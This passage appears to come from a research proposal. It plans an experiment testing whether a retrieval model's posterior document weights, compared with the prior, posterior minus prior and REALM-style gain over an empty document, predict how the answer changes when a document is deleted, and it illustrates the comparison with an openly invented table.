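The experiment should compare the posterior with three other scores that the system can calculate from the same runs: the prior, the posterior minus the prior, and the gain over an empty document, which is REALM's retrieval utility. The next table gives an invented example from each group. The two-document row uses the weather page from the earlier example and assumes that the model gives "Savrak, sunny" a probability of 0.002 with no document.

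| Group | Document deleted | Prior | Posterior | Posterior minus prior | Gain over an empty document | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | Page that states the fact | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| Invented fact | Only source | 0.60 | 0.99 | +0.39 | 3.8 | Different |
| Duplicates | One of two copies | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 3.8 | Same |
| Two documents | Weather page | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 3.8 | Different |

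None of the four scores separates the answers that change from those that stay the same. The posterior is high for the known fact, where deletion has no effect, and low for the weather page, where deletion changes the answer. Subtracting the prior corrects the score for the known fact but not for the weather page. The gain over an empty document works for both, but it can't show that a duplicate makes one copy unnecessary. Real results will be less clear-cut, but the example shows why a single average across all the groups would hide important differences between them.

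The researchers should calculate the rank correlation between the documents' scores and their removal effects, first within each question and then across all the questions together. A document's removal effect is how often the new answers lose the fact. The researchers should treat near-zero effects as ties, because their order is mostly noise. A posterior could rank the documents correctly within every question and still correlate poorly with the effects across questions, since its weights add up to one for each question whether the documents mattered or not.

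The prior is the most important baseline, because beating it would show that updating the weights improves the explanation. The posterior will probably beat the prior for invented facts with one source, where the model can only guess when given any other document, but add little for known facts. If the gain over an empty document separates these two groups as clearly as it does in the table, a system should display that gain beside the weights.

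The four groups would show when the posterior fails, but not how often users would encounter these failures. That frequency depends on how many everyday questions the model can answer from memory and how often the retrieved documents repeat one another. The researchers should therefore also run the deletions on an unfiltered sample of everyday questions, with the documents a real retriever returns.
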